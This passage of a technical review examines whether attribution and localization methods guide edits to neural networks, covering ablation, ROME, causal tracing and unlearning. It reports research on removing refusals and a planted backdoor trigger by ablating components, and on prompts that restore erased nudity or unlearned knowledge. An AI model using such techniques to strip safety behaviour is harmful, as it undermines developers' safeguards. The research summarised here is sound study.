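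These results would be hard to explain if the scores were uninformative. But the paper doesn't show that COAR's better forecasts led to better edits. Neither the five experiments nor the appendix on editing includes edits chosen by leave-one-out, gradient-times-parameter or the other methods that forecast less accurately than COAR. An editor uses only the extreme end of the ranking, and a method with much worse forecasts might pick the same three or eight filters. Comparing edits on two of the paper's models would help test whether better forecasts matter. COAR predicted far better than leave-one-out on ResNet-50, but Shah and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the vision transformer, where the average correlations were 0.76 for COAR and 0.65 for leave-one-out. If better forecasts lead to better edits, COAR's edits should beat those of leave-one-out by much more on ResNet-50 than on the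 vision transformer.

### Removing skills from language models

Bair and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison between ways of choosing attention heads in their compressed-sensing work. They looked for the heads behind four skills in six Llama and Qwen models, and ablated five heads per skill. They measured damage as the average drop in accuracy on four general tests, covering everyday situations, yes-or-no questions about a text, school science and the broad exam MMLU.

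| Skill | Fall on the skill, in points | Fall on the general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing code | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The ranges cover all six models. Edits chosen using one test of a skill also affected performance on another test of the same skill. In the largest Llama model, editing the heads chosen using math word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and editing those chosen using arithmetic lowered accuracy on the word problems by 37.2 points.

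Fitting scores to random joint ablations didn't consistently pick better heads than testing each head alone. On swearing, the five heads chosen from 200 random ablations lowered the score by 85.4 points, compared with 59.9 for the five that did the most damage individually. On code the two choices were about equal, at 16.0 and 17.0 points, and on rhyming the individually chosen heads lowered the score more, by 43.4 points against 34.5. Random ablations took far less compute every time. Bair and colleagues didn't report how well either set of scores predicts unseen ablations, so their comparison of chosen heads is little evidence about predictive accuracy.

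The damage figures are small partly because Bair and colleagues removed what they call universal heads, which nearly everything depends on, from their lists before measuring the edits. The method sometimes selects these heads because, unlike COAR-Edit, it has no reference set and scores heads only by their effect on the target skill. Ablating just one of these heads in the largest Llama model lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points and general test scores by 37.9, and on multiple-choice questions the model gave every answer an extremely low probability. A high score therefore shows that the target skill depends on a head, but separate tests are needed to find out what else depends on it.

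On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, no way of choosing heads produced a large drop in accuracy in the largest Llama model. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating one or two heads reduced accuracy to chance, but it did the same on MMLU, which uses the same multiple-choice format. Those heads probably handle the format rather than the dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues use ablations to locate a model's skills and don't present them as a reliable way to erase anything.

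### Erasing and strengthening concepts in image generators

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same argument, from attribution to editing, to image generators. Their method, CAD, scores each weight by multiplying it by a gradient, then uses the scores for two kinds of edit. CAD-Erase sets to zero the weights that contribute most to a concept. CAD-Amplify zeroes the weights with the most negative scores, which should make the concept more likely to appear.

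To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues compare what the generator computes when prompted with the object's name and with nothing, and score each weight by its contribution to the difference. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time, zeroing 0.1% of the weights in each edit. A separate classifier then checked 500 generated pictures of each kind. Averaged over the ten edits, the share of pictures in which it recognised the intended object fell from 78.2% to 1.8% for the erased object, and from 78.2% to 71.2% for the nine objects the edit was meant to spare. Nguyen and colleagues call this a slight compromise and suggest that some weights serve several concepts. UCE, a rival method that writes new values into weights instead of zeroing them, erased slightly less but did considerably less damage, with shares of 3.3% for the erased objects and 78.9%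 for the others.

CAD-Erase did best on nudity. With 4,702 prompts that tend to produce it, an automatic detector found 798 instances in the original model's pictures and 43 after the edit, fewer than with any of the four rival methods. To measure damage, Nguyen and colleagues generated pictures from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes. The edited model's pictures matched their captions almost as well as the original's and scored closer to real photographs. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, CAD-Erase only reduced the count from 761 to 277. A rival method, RECE, got it down to 18 but weakened the match between pictures and captions more than CAD-Erase did. Attackers with access to the edited weights of version 1.4 could also write prompts that brought nudity back in about two thirds of attempts, so much of the concept must still have been in the model.

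The strengthening edits provide a different kind of support for the view, because they test whether negative scores are meaningful. After CAD-Amplify, the share of pictures with a recognisable cassette player rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and the share with a recognisable chain saw rose from 69.0% to 98.2%. The other objects lost between 0.4 and 4.0 points. If the method only found important weights, we would not expect deleting some of them to produce improvements.

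The success of CAD-Erase depended heavily on which layers Nguyen and colleagues edited. They ablated weights only in the generator's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately. When they used the same scoring rule in the layers that bring in the text prompt, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 25.4% of pictures, and its accuracy on the other objects dropped to 42.3%. They conclude that weights outside the feed-forward layers are much more entangled. An editor would not have learned this from the scores for the target concept, because they describe only that concept.

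### Using attribution to nominate components

The most recent of these extensions, *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives attribution a smaller role, using it to nominate components and then testing every nomination. Jin, Zhang and colleagues prefer ablation to writing new weights for a reason that Shah and colleagues would recognise: the effects of new weights are hard to predict, whereas zeroing a component's output certainly removes whatever it produced. It is less certain how later layers will react, and most of the procedure deals with that.

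In Jin and colleagues' method, an operator describes the behaviour to remove, such as a model's claim to be a particular product, and supplies prompts that bring it out. A second language model reads each response and marks the first word that reveals the behaviour. The researchers score the components one layer at a time, using a linear approximation of everything after that layer to estimate how strongly each component pushes the model towards the marked word. They then subtract the component's push in comparable responses where the behaviour is absent. The highest-scoring components become candidates for editing.

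They then ablate each candidate in turn, run all the prompts again, and usually keep the ablation only if at least one failing prompt now passes and the total number of failures hasn't gone up. They repeat this until no response shows the behaviour. In a second stage, they switch components back on, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, as long as the behaviour doesn't return and the model still passes ten prompts that test its general abilities.

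The loop is necessary because the behaviour often comes back in another form. When Jin and colleagues removed Qwen3.5-4B's claim to be Qwen, the model began to mention Alibaba, its maker, instead. Removing both took 41 rounds and 115 ablated components. If the scores had been enough to choose the edit, those rounds would not have been needed. The second stage then restored 77 of the 115 components, so two thirds of those that had passed a trial were unnecessary in the final set.

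The results were good on the behaviours themselves. The procedure removed claims about identity, training cutoff and memory length in all nine runs, and refusals to write adult fiction in all three, with no trace on held-out prompts. There were only three held-out prompts for each type of claim and ten for the refusals. The cost varied enormously:

| Behaviour removed | Components finally ablated | Instruction-following score, before → after |
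|---|---|---|
| GLM's false claim to be Claude | 4 | 78.0 → 78.4 |
| Qwen's claim to be Qwen | 38 | 82.1 → 79.1 |
| GLM's refusals | 42 | 78.0 → 60.6 |
| Qwen's refusals | 56 | 82.1 → 58.8 |

After the last edit, Qwen passed all ten general prompts that guided the second stage, but its instruction-following score fell by 23 points and its MMLU score by more than 12. For refusals, subtracting a single direction from the model's activations kept benchmark scores at their original level, although it left traces of refusal in two of the three cases.

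Jin and colleagues also removed a behaviour they had planted, a secret phrase that made Qwen say that two different strings were equal. When training had changed only eight neurons in one layer, the loop ablated nine components, two of them among the eight. The second stage restored all but one of the nine, and the model's performance did not drop. When they spread the same behaviour over 24 neurons in three layers, the loop had to ablate 315 components. Even after the second stage restored more than half of them, the instruction-following score had fallen from 79.5 to 64.5. They suggest that developers could protect safety behaviours by deliberately spreading them out, so that nobody could remove them without harming the model.

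### The limits that the authors set

Shah and colleagues make the strong claim that "accurate component attribution *alone* can directly inform model editing". They say this knowing that Peter Hase and colleagues had found that locating a fact in a language model doesn't necessarily help to edit it. They are more modest about ablation, a coarse tool that they don't present as the best way to edit a model. They wanted to test what the attribution scores are good for and to find out whether an editor can change a large model's behaviour without using gradients.

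They also acknowledge that the forecasts get worse as the share of components ablated moves away from the share used in fitting, and edits of three or eight filters ablate a far smaller share. They suggest that decision trees or other nonlinear models might predict the effects of ablations better and so lead to better edits.

They also suggest combining COAR with gradient-based training, so that an editor could make fine adjustments to the chosen components instead of deleting them. Nguyen and colleagues propose something similar for image generators. This would probably do less damage, but part of the original argument would no longer apply, because COAR's scores don't predict the effects of training weights to new values.

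## The view that locating a behaviour does not tell you where to edit

A year before Shah and colleagues argued that attribution can guide edits, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a language model held a fact was almost no help in predicting where overwriting it would succeed. They located each of 652 facts with a method called causal tracing, then overwrote those facts at different depths in the model, mainly with a method called ROME. Both methods come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

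### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the subject, "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
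3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the saved activation from one layer at one word position, and see how far the probability recovers.

Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction of what the noise destroyed:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy).

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy run. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect at that location would be 0.5.

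Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

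### ROME

ROME (rank-one model editing) writes one new fact into one MLP block. It treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input vector k identifies the subject, and the output Wk contains the information stored about that subject.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds k by averaging the inputs to W over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to search for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes W so that k produces v*. After the edit, the output for any input x is

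Wx + s(x)(v* − Wk), where s(x) = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k.

The matrix C summarises which inputs are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. For the Space Needle, s(x) is 1 and the output is exactly v*. For an input that has little in common with k, s(x) is close to 0 and the output barely changes. MEMIT, a later method by largely the same researchers, spreads the change over several adjacent layers and can write many facts at once.

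On 7,500 test cases with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rewordings. The right answer was still more probable for 75.4% of related subjects, down from 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and at different word positions. Edits carried over to rewordings best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where the tracing effects had also peaked. They took this to confirm that the facts are stored there.

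That comparison used averages over many facts, and an average can peak in the middle layers even when many individual facts peak elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4 to 9 of that model, but many facts had their largest tracing effect outside this range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at layer 6 should work less well for these facts than for the others.

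### The test on 652 facts

The 652 facts came from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues had built, and all were facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, Hase and colleagues computed a tracing effect at every layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers together. They then used ROME to write a false answer at nine different layers, and measured success with a rewrite score:

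rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful for facts that appeared to be stored there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

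The result held on a second dataset, on GPT-2 XL, and when ten layers were restored at a time instead of five. The paper also considers the possibility that every layer stores part of each fact, in which case editing almost any layer would work. If location matters for any facts, it should matter for the 74 whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but for those facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

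### Whether the test could have detected a relationship

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for tracing or any other measure to predict. The correlation of −0.13 comes from layer 6, where the average score was 99%, so it describes small differences among edits that almost all worked.

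The 94.7% is also less informative than it looks. If ROME scored exactly 1 at eight of the nine layers and 0 at the last, layer 28, the standard deviation of all the scores would be 0.31. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply an actual standard deviation of about 0.32, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at layer 28. The choice of layer therefore seems to matter mainly because edits to the last one fail.

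Weaker editing methods make for a fairer test because they leave much more of the variance in rewrite scores for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with MEMIT on five layers and with constrained fine-tuning, which trains the weights of one layer or five while limiting how far each weight can move. The choice of layer now explained between 67.7% and 77.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 0.2 percentage points.

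Scores also had more room to vary on another measure of ROME's success, whether the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that score, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Even this small addition may not help someone choose where to edit. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting the fact, handling reworded prompts and leaving related subjects unchanged, success was somewhat lower at most layers for facts with larger tracing effects. Some of the remaining variance may be noise that no method could predict, but ROME's near-perfect success doesn't account for how poorly tracing predicts the success of edits.

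### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing and ROME act in different places and have different effects. Tracing raises the probability of the right answer when the subject is noisy, whereas ROME raises the probability of a wrong answer when the subject is intact. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. Their example prompt is about the Autonomous University of Madrid, and the correct completion is "Spain". The table gives the results for the original problem, which they call Error Injection, and for the four variants, across all four editing methods.

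| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 6.7% to 75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 38.3% to 90.5% | 1.1 points |
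| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 34.5% to 69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing, and tracing helped most there. The gain of 3.2 points came from fine-tuning five layers. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose where to edit.

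Fact Erasure matters more in practice because it resembles what people want from unlearning. Tracing added almost nothing there either, though one might expect that knowing where a fact is stored would help to remove it, even if it didn't help to write a new one.

Hase and colleagues also tried ablation instead of causal tracing. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five adjacent layers and measured what share of the right answer's probability was lost. This share was also nearly uncorrelated with ROME's success at writing a false answer into the model, so the weak correlation isn't specific to tracing's method of adding noise and restoring activations.

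### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact when the model runs normally, whereas an editor needs to know where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Even when tracing correctly identifies a layer, the best layer to edit can be a different one.

This is possible because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which later layers read. Suppose that layers 10 to 14 together add 5 points in favour of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 12 points in favour of "Paris". Tracing would correctly locate the fact in layers 10 to 14, but the model would now answer "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME often overrides information in this way, and summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it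 happens that some do."

ROME's design makes it easy to override the old answer. It searches for any output v* that makes the rest of the model give the new answer, whether or not the old answer is stored in W. If other layers contribute strongly to "Seattle", the search can find a v* that contributes more strongly to "Paris".

Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They drew on evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect on a model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and say this would make their own hypothesis surprising. They left that hypothesis for others to test.

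Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a more detailed mechanism. An MLP block computes a long vector of hidden activations and compresses it into a shorter output. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the hidden vector has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden directions have no effect on the output.

Suppose the activations for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum differ along d, one of these invisible directions. Another direction, q, could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it is normally dormant. Now suppose we patch only the part of the activation that lies along v = (d + q)/√2. If the two prompts differ by 4 along d and by 0 along q, the patch adds 2d + 2q. The 2d has no effect, but the 2q changes the answer. The layer played no part in distinguishing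 the two landmarks until the patch connected d to q.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find such directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answers to factual prompts. The effect disappeared when they removed the invisible part of the direction. Replacing the MLP block's entire hidden activation, as ordinary activation patching does, had a negligible effect. On another task, in which a smaller model completes a sentence with the right name, they found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

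They then showed that, across a wide range of middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention of this kind. Editing an MLP block between the part of the model that identifies the subject and the part that produces the answer can therefore work even if the block had no role in recalling the fact. This would explain why ROME succeeds at so many layers, and why an edit to a layer can work even when ordinary patching correctly shows that the layer is unimportant.

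### Editing as a check on localization

Researchers often find neurons or layers that seem to hold a behaviour, edit them, and count the expected change in behaviour as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that do this, including the one by Meng and colleagues. A successful edit shows that those components can control the behaviour, but not that the edit had to be made there or that an edit elsewhere would have worked less well.

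Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed an example in which this kind of evidence looked excellent but was misleading. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. They then tried the same procedure on 16 different random selections of 16 heads, which worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect.

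The comparison with random heads, which many studies omit, confounded the choice of heads with the quality of the edit. The procedure computed its vectors from the same activations used to choose the heads, so a head whose output barely separates true from false answers also gives a noisy, ineffective vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the *best* edit at any given set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads was about as good as training the whole model to be truthful, but the best edit at 16 random heads was often just as good.

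They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five had scored well on the classifier test. The chosen heads still had a slight advantage in multiple-choice scores, so they may be connected to truthfulness in some way that doesn't show up in what the model writes.

This is one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to steer from many places. But one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behaviour is located. To support a claim about location, a researcher would have to compare the best edit at the proposed location with the best edits elsewhere.

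The problem is less severe for ablations. A trained vector can take any value, so the search can create a new way of producing the behaviour, whereas an ablation has only one setting and mostly works by removing something the model was using. If ablating a few filters removes a behaviour and ablating others doesn't, that is fairly good evidence that the model relied on those few, although, as noted earlier, the substituted value may itself do harm.

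### Later evidence

In the most careful recent comparison, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted causal tracing and MEMIT to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. In both LLaDA and Dream, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, the same place Meng and colleagues had found in ordinary models.

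Park and Jo checked the location with two other methods. One used gradients to estimate each MLP output's contribution to the answer, and the other, a knockout, set the MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers to zero. They then edited facts in every group of four adjacent layers and compared the layer rankings from each method and from the edits. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

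| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Three methods that work in different ways agreed closely about where Dream recalls facts, so a tracing error is unlikely to explain the low figure of 0.33. Edits to Dream succeeded across a much wider range of layers than those where recall was concentrated. As with ROME on GPT-J, a ranking of layers means little when edits work nearly everywhere. An editor who followed the traces would still have chosen layers where edits work.

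In LLaDA, the rankings from tracing and editing match very well. But these rankings are averages over different sets of facts, like the averages that Meng and colleagues compared, so they can't show whether an individual fact is easiest to edit where its own trace peaks. Hase and colleagues tested that directly and found no useful relationship. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying edits, without relying on the traces.

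In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject's name, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last token.

A good location doesn't guarantee a good edit. LLaDA and LLaMA-3, an ordinary language model of the same size, recall facts in roughly the same place. Edits succeeded in 92% of cases in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA-3 when the new answer was one token long, but in 27% and 89% when it was four tokens long. MEMIT computed the edit for a row of blanks, but LLaDA also has to continue from partly completed answers. When Park and Jo included partly completed answers in the search for the vector to write, success in LLaDA rose to 73%, though they edited the same layers.

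Another way to choose a layer is to look at the planned edit itself. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a method that uses gradients for both the old answer and the new one. It consistently gave better edits than choosing layers by causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing. So analysis before an edit can help to choose the layer. Tracing may do worse partly because it uses only the old answer.

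Some researchers now edit models without localizing the behaviour first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model's moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at a software toolkit's default layer, with no tracing. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that a fixed early-to-middle layer is a better choice than a layer chosen by tracing each fact. Tracing still contributed to such defaults. ROME's usual layer in GPT-J came from traces averaged over many facts, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to show the importance of MLP blocks at the end of the subject's name.

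### How far the result reaches

Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in English, in two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they caution against applying their conclusions to every method of localization and editing. More importantly for component attribution, nobody had fitted the tracing effects to predict unseen ablations or scored them on such predictions, as Shah and colleagues did with COAR. A defender of attribution could therefore say that the experiment only shows what happens when the localization method is poor.

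The zeroing check weakens that defence. Hase and colleagues measured the effect of each ablation directly, so no forecast could have been more accurate, yet the measurements didn't predict where ROME would succeed. Even a perfect attribution can therefore fail to show where to write new weights. However, the check covered only groups of adjacent layers, and Hase and colleagues did not test scores fitted to many random joint ablations. A direct test would be to fit COAR to the MLP components of GPT-J for a few hundred facts, and compare each layer's total score with the success of Fact Erasure at that layer.

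In Fact Erasure, Hase and colleagues trained or computed new weights to make the answer less probable, so an edit's success could differ from the measured effect. If they had instead erased facts by ablation, zeroing the same MLP outputs, each edit's success on its own prompt would have been the same number as the measured effect. The open questions would have been whether the erasure carried over to rewordings and what else it damaged.

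Shah and colleagues reply to Hase and colleagues from this position. They describe the usefulness of localization for editing as contested, citing the results on factual edits against it, and some experiments with known storage locations and the success of COAR-Edit for it. Overriding is also much less of a concern for their edits, which are all ablations, because setting weights to zero can't write a stronger signal into a layer that had nothing to do with the behaviour.

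Ablating components by setting them to zero may stop a model from answering "Seattle", but it doesn't let the editor specify "Paris" instead, which is what ROME was built to do. Shah and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the components that COAR picks out, but that would bring back the problem found by Hase and colleagues, whose own fine-tuning edits were hardly more successful at the layers where tracing had located the fact than at other layers.

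## The view that edits work when the true location is known

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but their results leave open whether a better localization method would help. Proponents of a third view think that models keep knowledge in particular places and that edits work when they change those places. They attribute failed edits to localization methods that are inaccurate, or that accurately find something else, such as the components that put an answer into words.

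Work on image classifiers gave this view some early support. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) tried to make classifiers behave as if they had never trained on certain pictures, while changing only a small share of the weights. Always editing the deepest layers, or always the shallowest, made the classifier forget the pictures or kept it accurate, but never both. A method that chose weights to suit the pictures, then reset and retrained those weights, did better than earlier methods, including some that changed every weight. However, nobody knew where the classifiers stored their information about those pictures, so the result shows that some choices of weights are better than others, but the best choice need not be the true location.

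### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing directs edits to the wrong stage of recall. In their account, a language model names an athlete's sport in two steps. Early MLP layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP layers then read out the sport and turn it into the next word.

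Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues call both methods output tracing. They suspect these methods tend to pick out components in the read-out stage. An edit there would block one way of expressing the fact, but the fact would still enter the running total, and other components could use it to answer a differently worded question.

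To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probe's accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and over layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated those as the lookup layers. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they first identified the components that act directly on the answer, and then the MLP blocks that contribute most to those components.

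They edited the models by training only the chosen components. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of weights. In one experiment, the aim was to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player:

| Components trained | Right answers, original prompt | Right answers, multiple choice | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
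| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The edit guided by attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the prompt used for training, but the model still chose basketball in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers worked far better, but only modestly better than training the whole model. In this experiment, then, targeting the wrong location worsened the result more than targeting the right one improved it.

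The 11% for the lookup layers is also hard to interpret. There were four sports to choose from, so guessing would give 25%. Since basketball was the right answer for every athlete in the target set, a model could score below chance by avoiding that option, whatever it still encoded about the athletes.

Another experiment avoids this problem, because its target athletes came from all three sports. Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers chose the false sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. On CounterFact, lookup edits also generally carried over best to rewordings and affected related subjects least.

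The evidence on whether the old facts were still in the model is more mixed. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the target athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. However, Guo and colleagues report in an appendix that edits to random components, or to the whole model, were "competitive" with lookup edits on this test. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against output tracing but weaker evidence for targeting the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

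Probing results were similar. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still identify an athlete's original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, and it was least accurate after lookup edits. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training all the MLP blocks, or a random selection of them, worked about as well as training the lookup layers.

The explanation that edits generalize poorly because the method misses the lookup stage fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the read-out MLP blocks and only 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing selected 30% of the read-out weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so it didn't miss the lookup stage, but its edits still generalized poorly.

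These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they might seem to. The lookup layers are the same early layers for every athlete, and Hase and colleagues had also found that editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than editing a layer picked by tracing each fact. Neither study shows that locating a particular fact in a model helps to edit that fact.

### Damaging a single concept vector

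Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for much smaller locations. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a vector of weights, often called its value vector, to the running total in proportion to the neuron's activation. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the vector promotes it. For example, most of the top-scoring tokens for one vector might be fragments of names from the Harry Potter books. Hong and colleagues call a vector with such a clear theme a concept vector.

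The ConceptVectors benchmark contains 285 value vectors from two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA 2 and OLMo, each of which has 352,256 such vectors. To select them, researchers had GPT-4 rate how clear the theme of each candidate was, then reviewed the best ones by hand. They added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the noise changed the model's answers about the vector's concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

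The benchmark tests whether unlearning a concept changes its vector as well as the model's answers. One method, Needle, directly damages only the concept vector. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA 2. The first column compares the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, where 1 means they are the same. The other columns use BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the new answers matches that of the model's original answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

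| Method | Concept vector's top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, one version | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make the target answers less probable and other text more probable, and NPO trains it to treat the target answers as bad examples. Both barely changed the concept vector but changed the model's answers a lot, including those about other concepts, and were much less selective than Needle.

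The first column isn't evidence in Needle's favour, because Needle overwrites the vector that the column measures. Needle did worse than its rivals on the second column, since the model still gave many of its original answers about the target concept. Hong and colleagues suggest that other weights also hold information about the concept, which is plausible because Needle changed less than a thousandth of a percent of the model.

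Hong and colleagues got better evidence from prompts written to get around unlearning, which they tried on ten concepts with particularly strong vectors. In LLaMA 2, Needle kept the score for answers about the target concept at or below 0.05, while answers about other concepts scored 0.7 to 0.8. With fine-tuning methods that preserved the other concepts equally well, answers about the target scored over 0.4 higher than with Needle. The gap was smaller in OLMo. MEMIT, which changes far more weights than Needle, was also more robust to these prompts than fine-tuning.

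The activations of the concept vectors suggest how the answers came back. On ordinary questions, unlearning with gradient difference had reduced the average activation only from 2.50 to 2.14. All but one kind of prompt raised it again, to as much as 3.51. After unlearning, the model still contained the knowledge but used the vector slightly less, and the right prompt could reverse that change.

Hong and colleagues say they chose concepts with a clear vector that affects the model's answers, so their results show that damaging such a vector can work well, but not how many concepts have one. Models often encode several concepts in overlapping sets of weights, which would make this kind of edit less selective.

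### Why an attribution method can't supply its own ground truth

Hong and colleagues call Needle an oracle, but they inferred each concept's location from the tokens a vector promotes and from the effect of adding noise. Nobody knows where else LLaMA 2 might contain information about Harry Potter.

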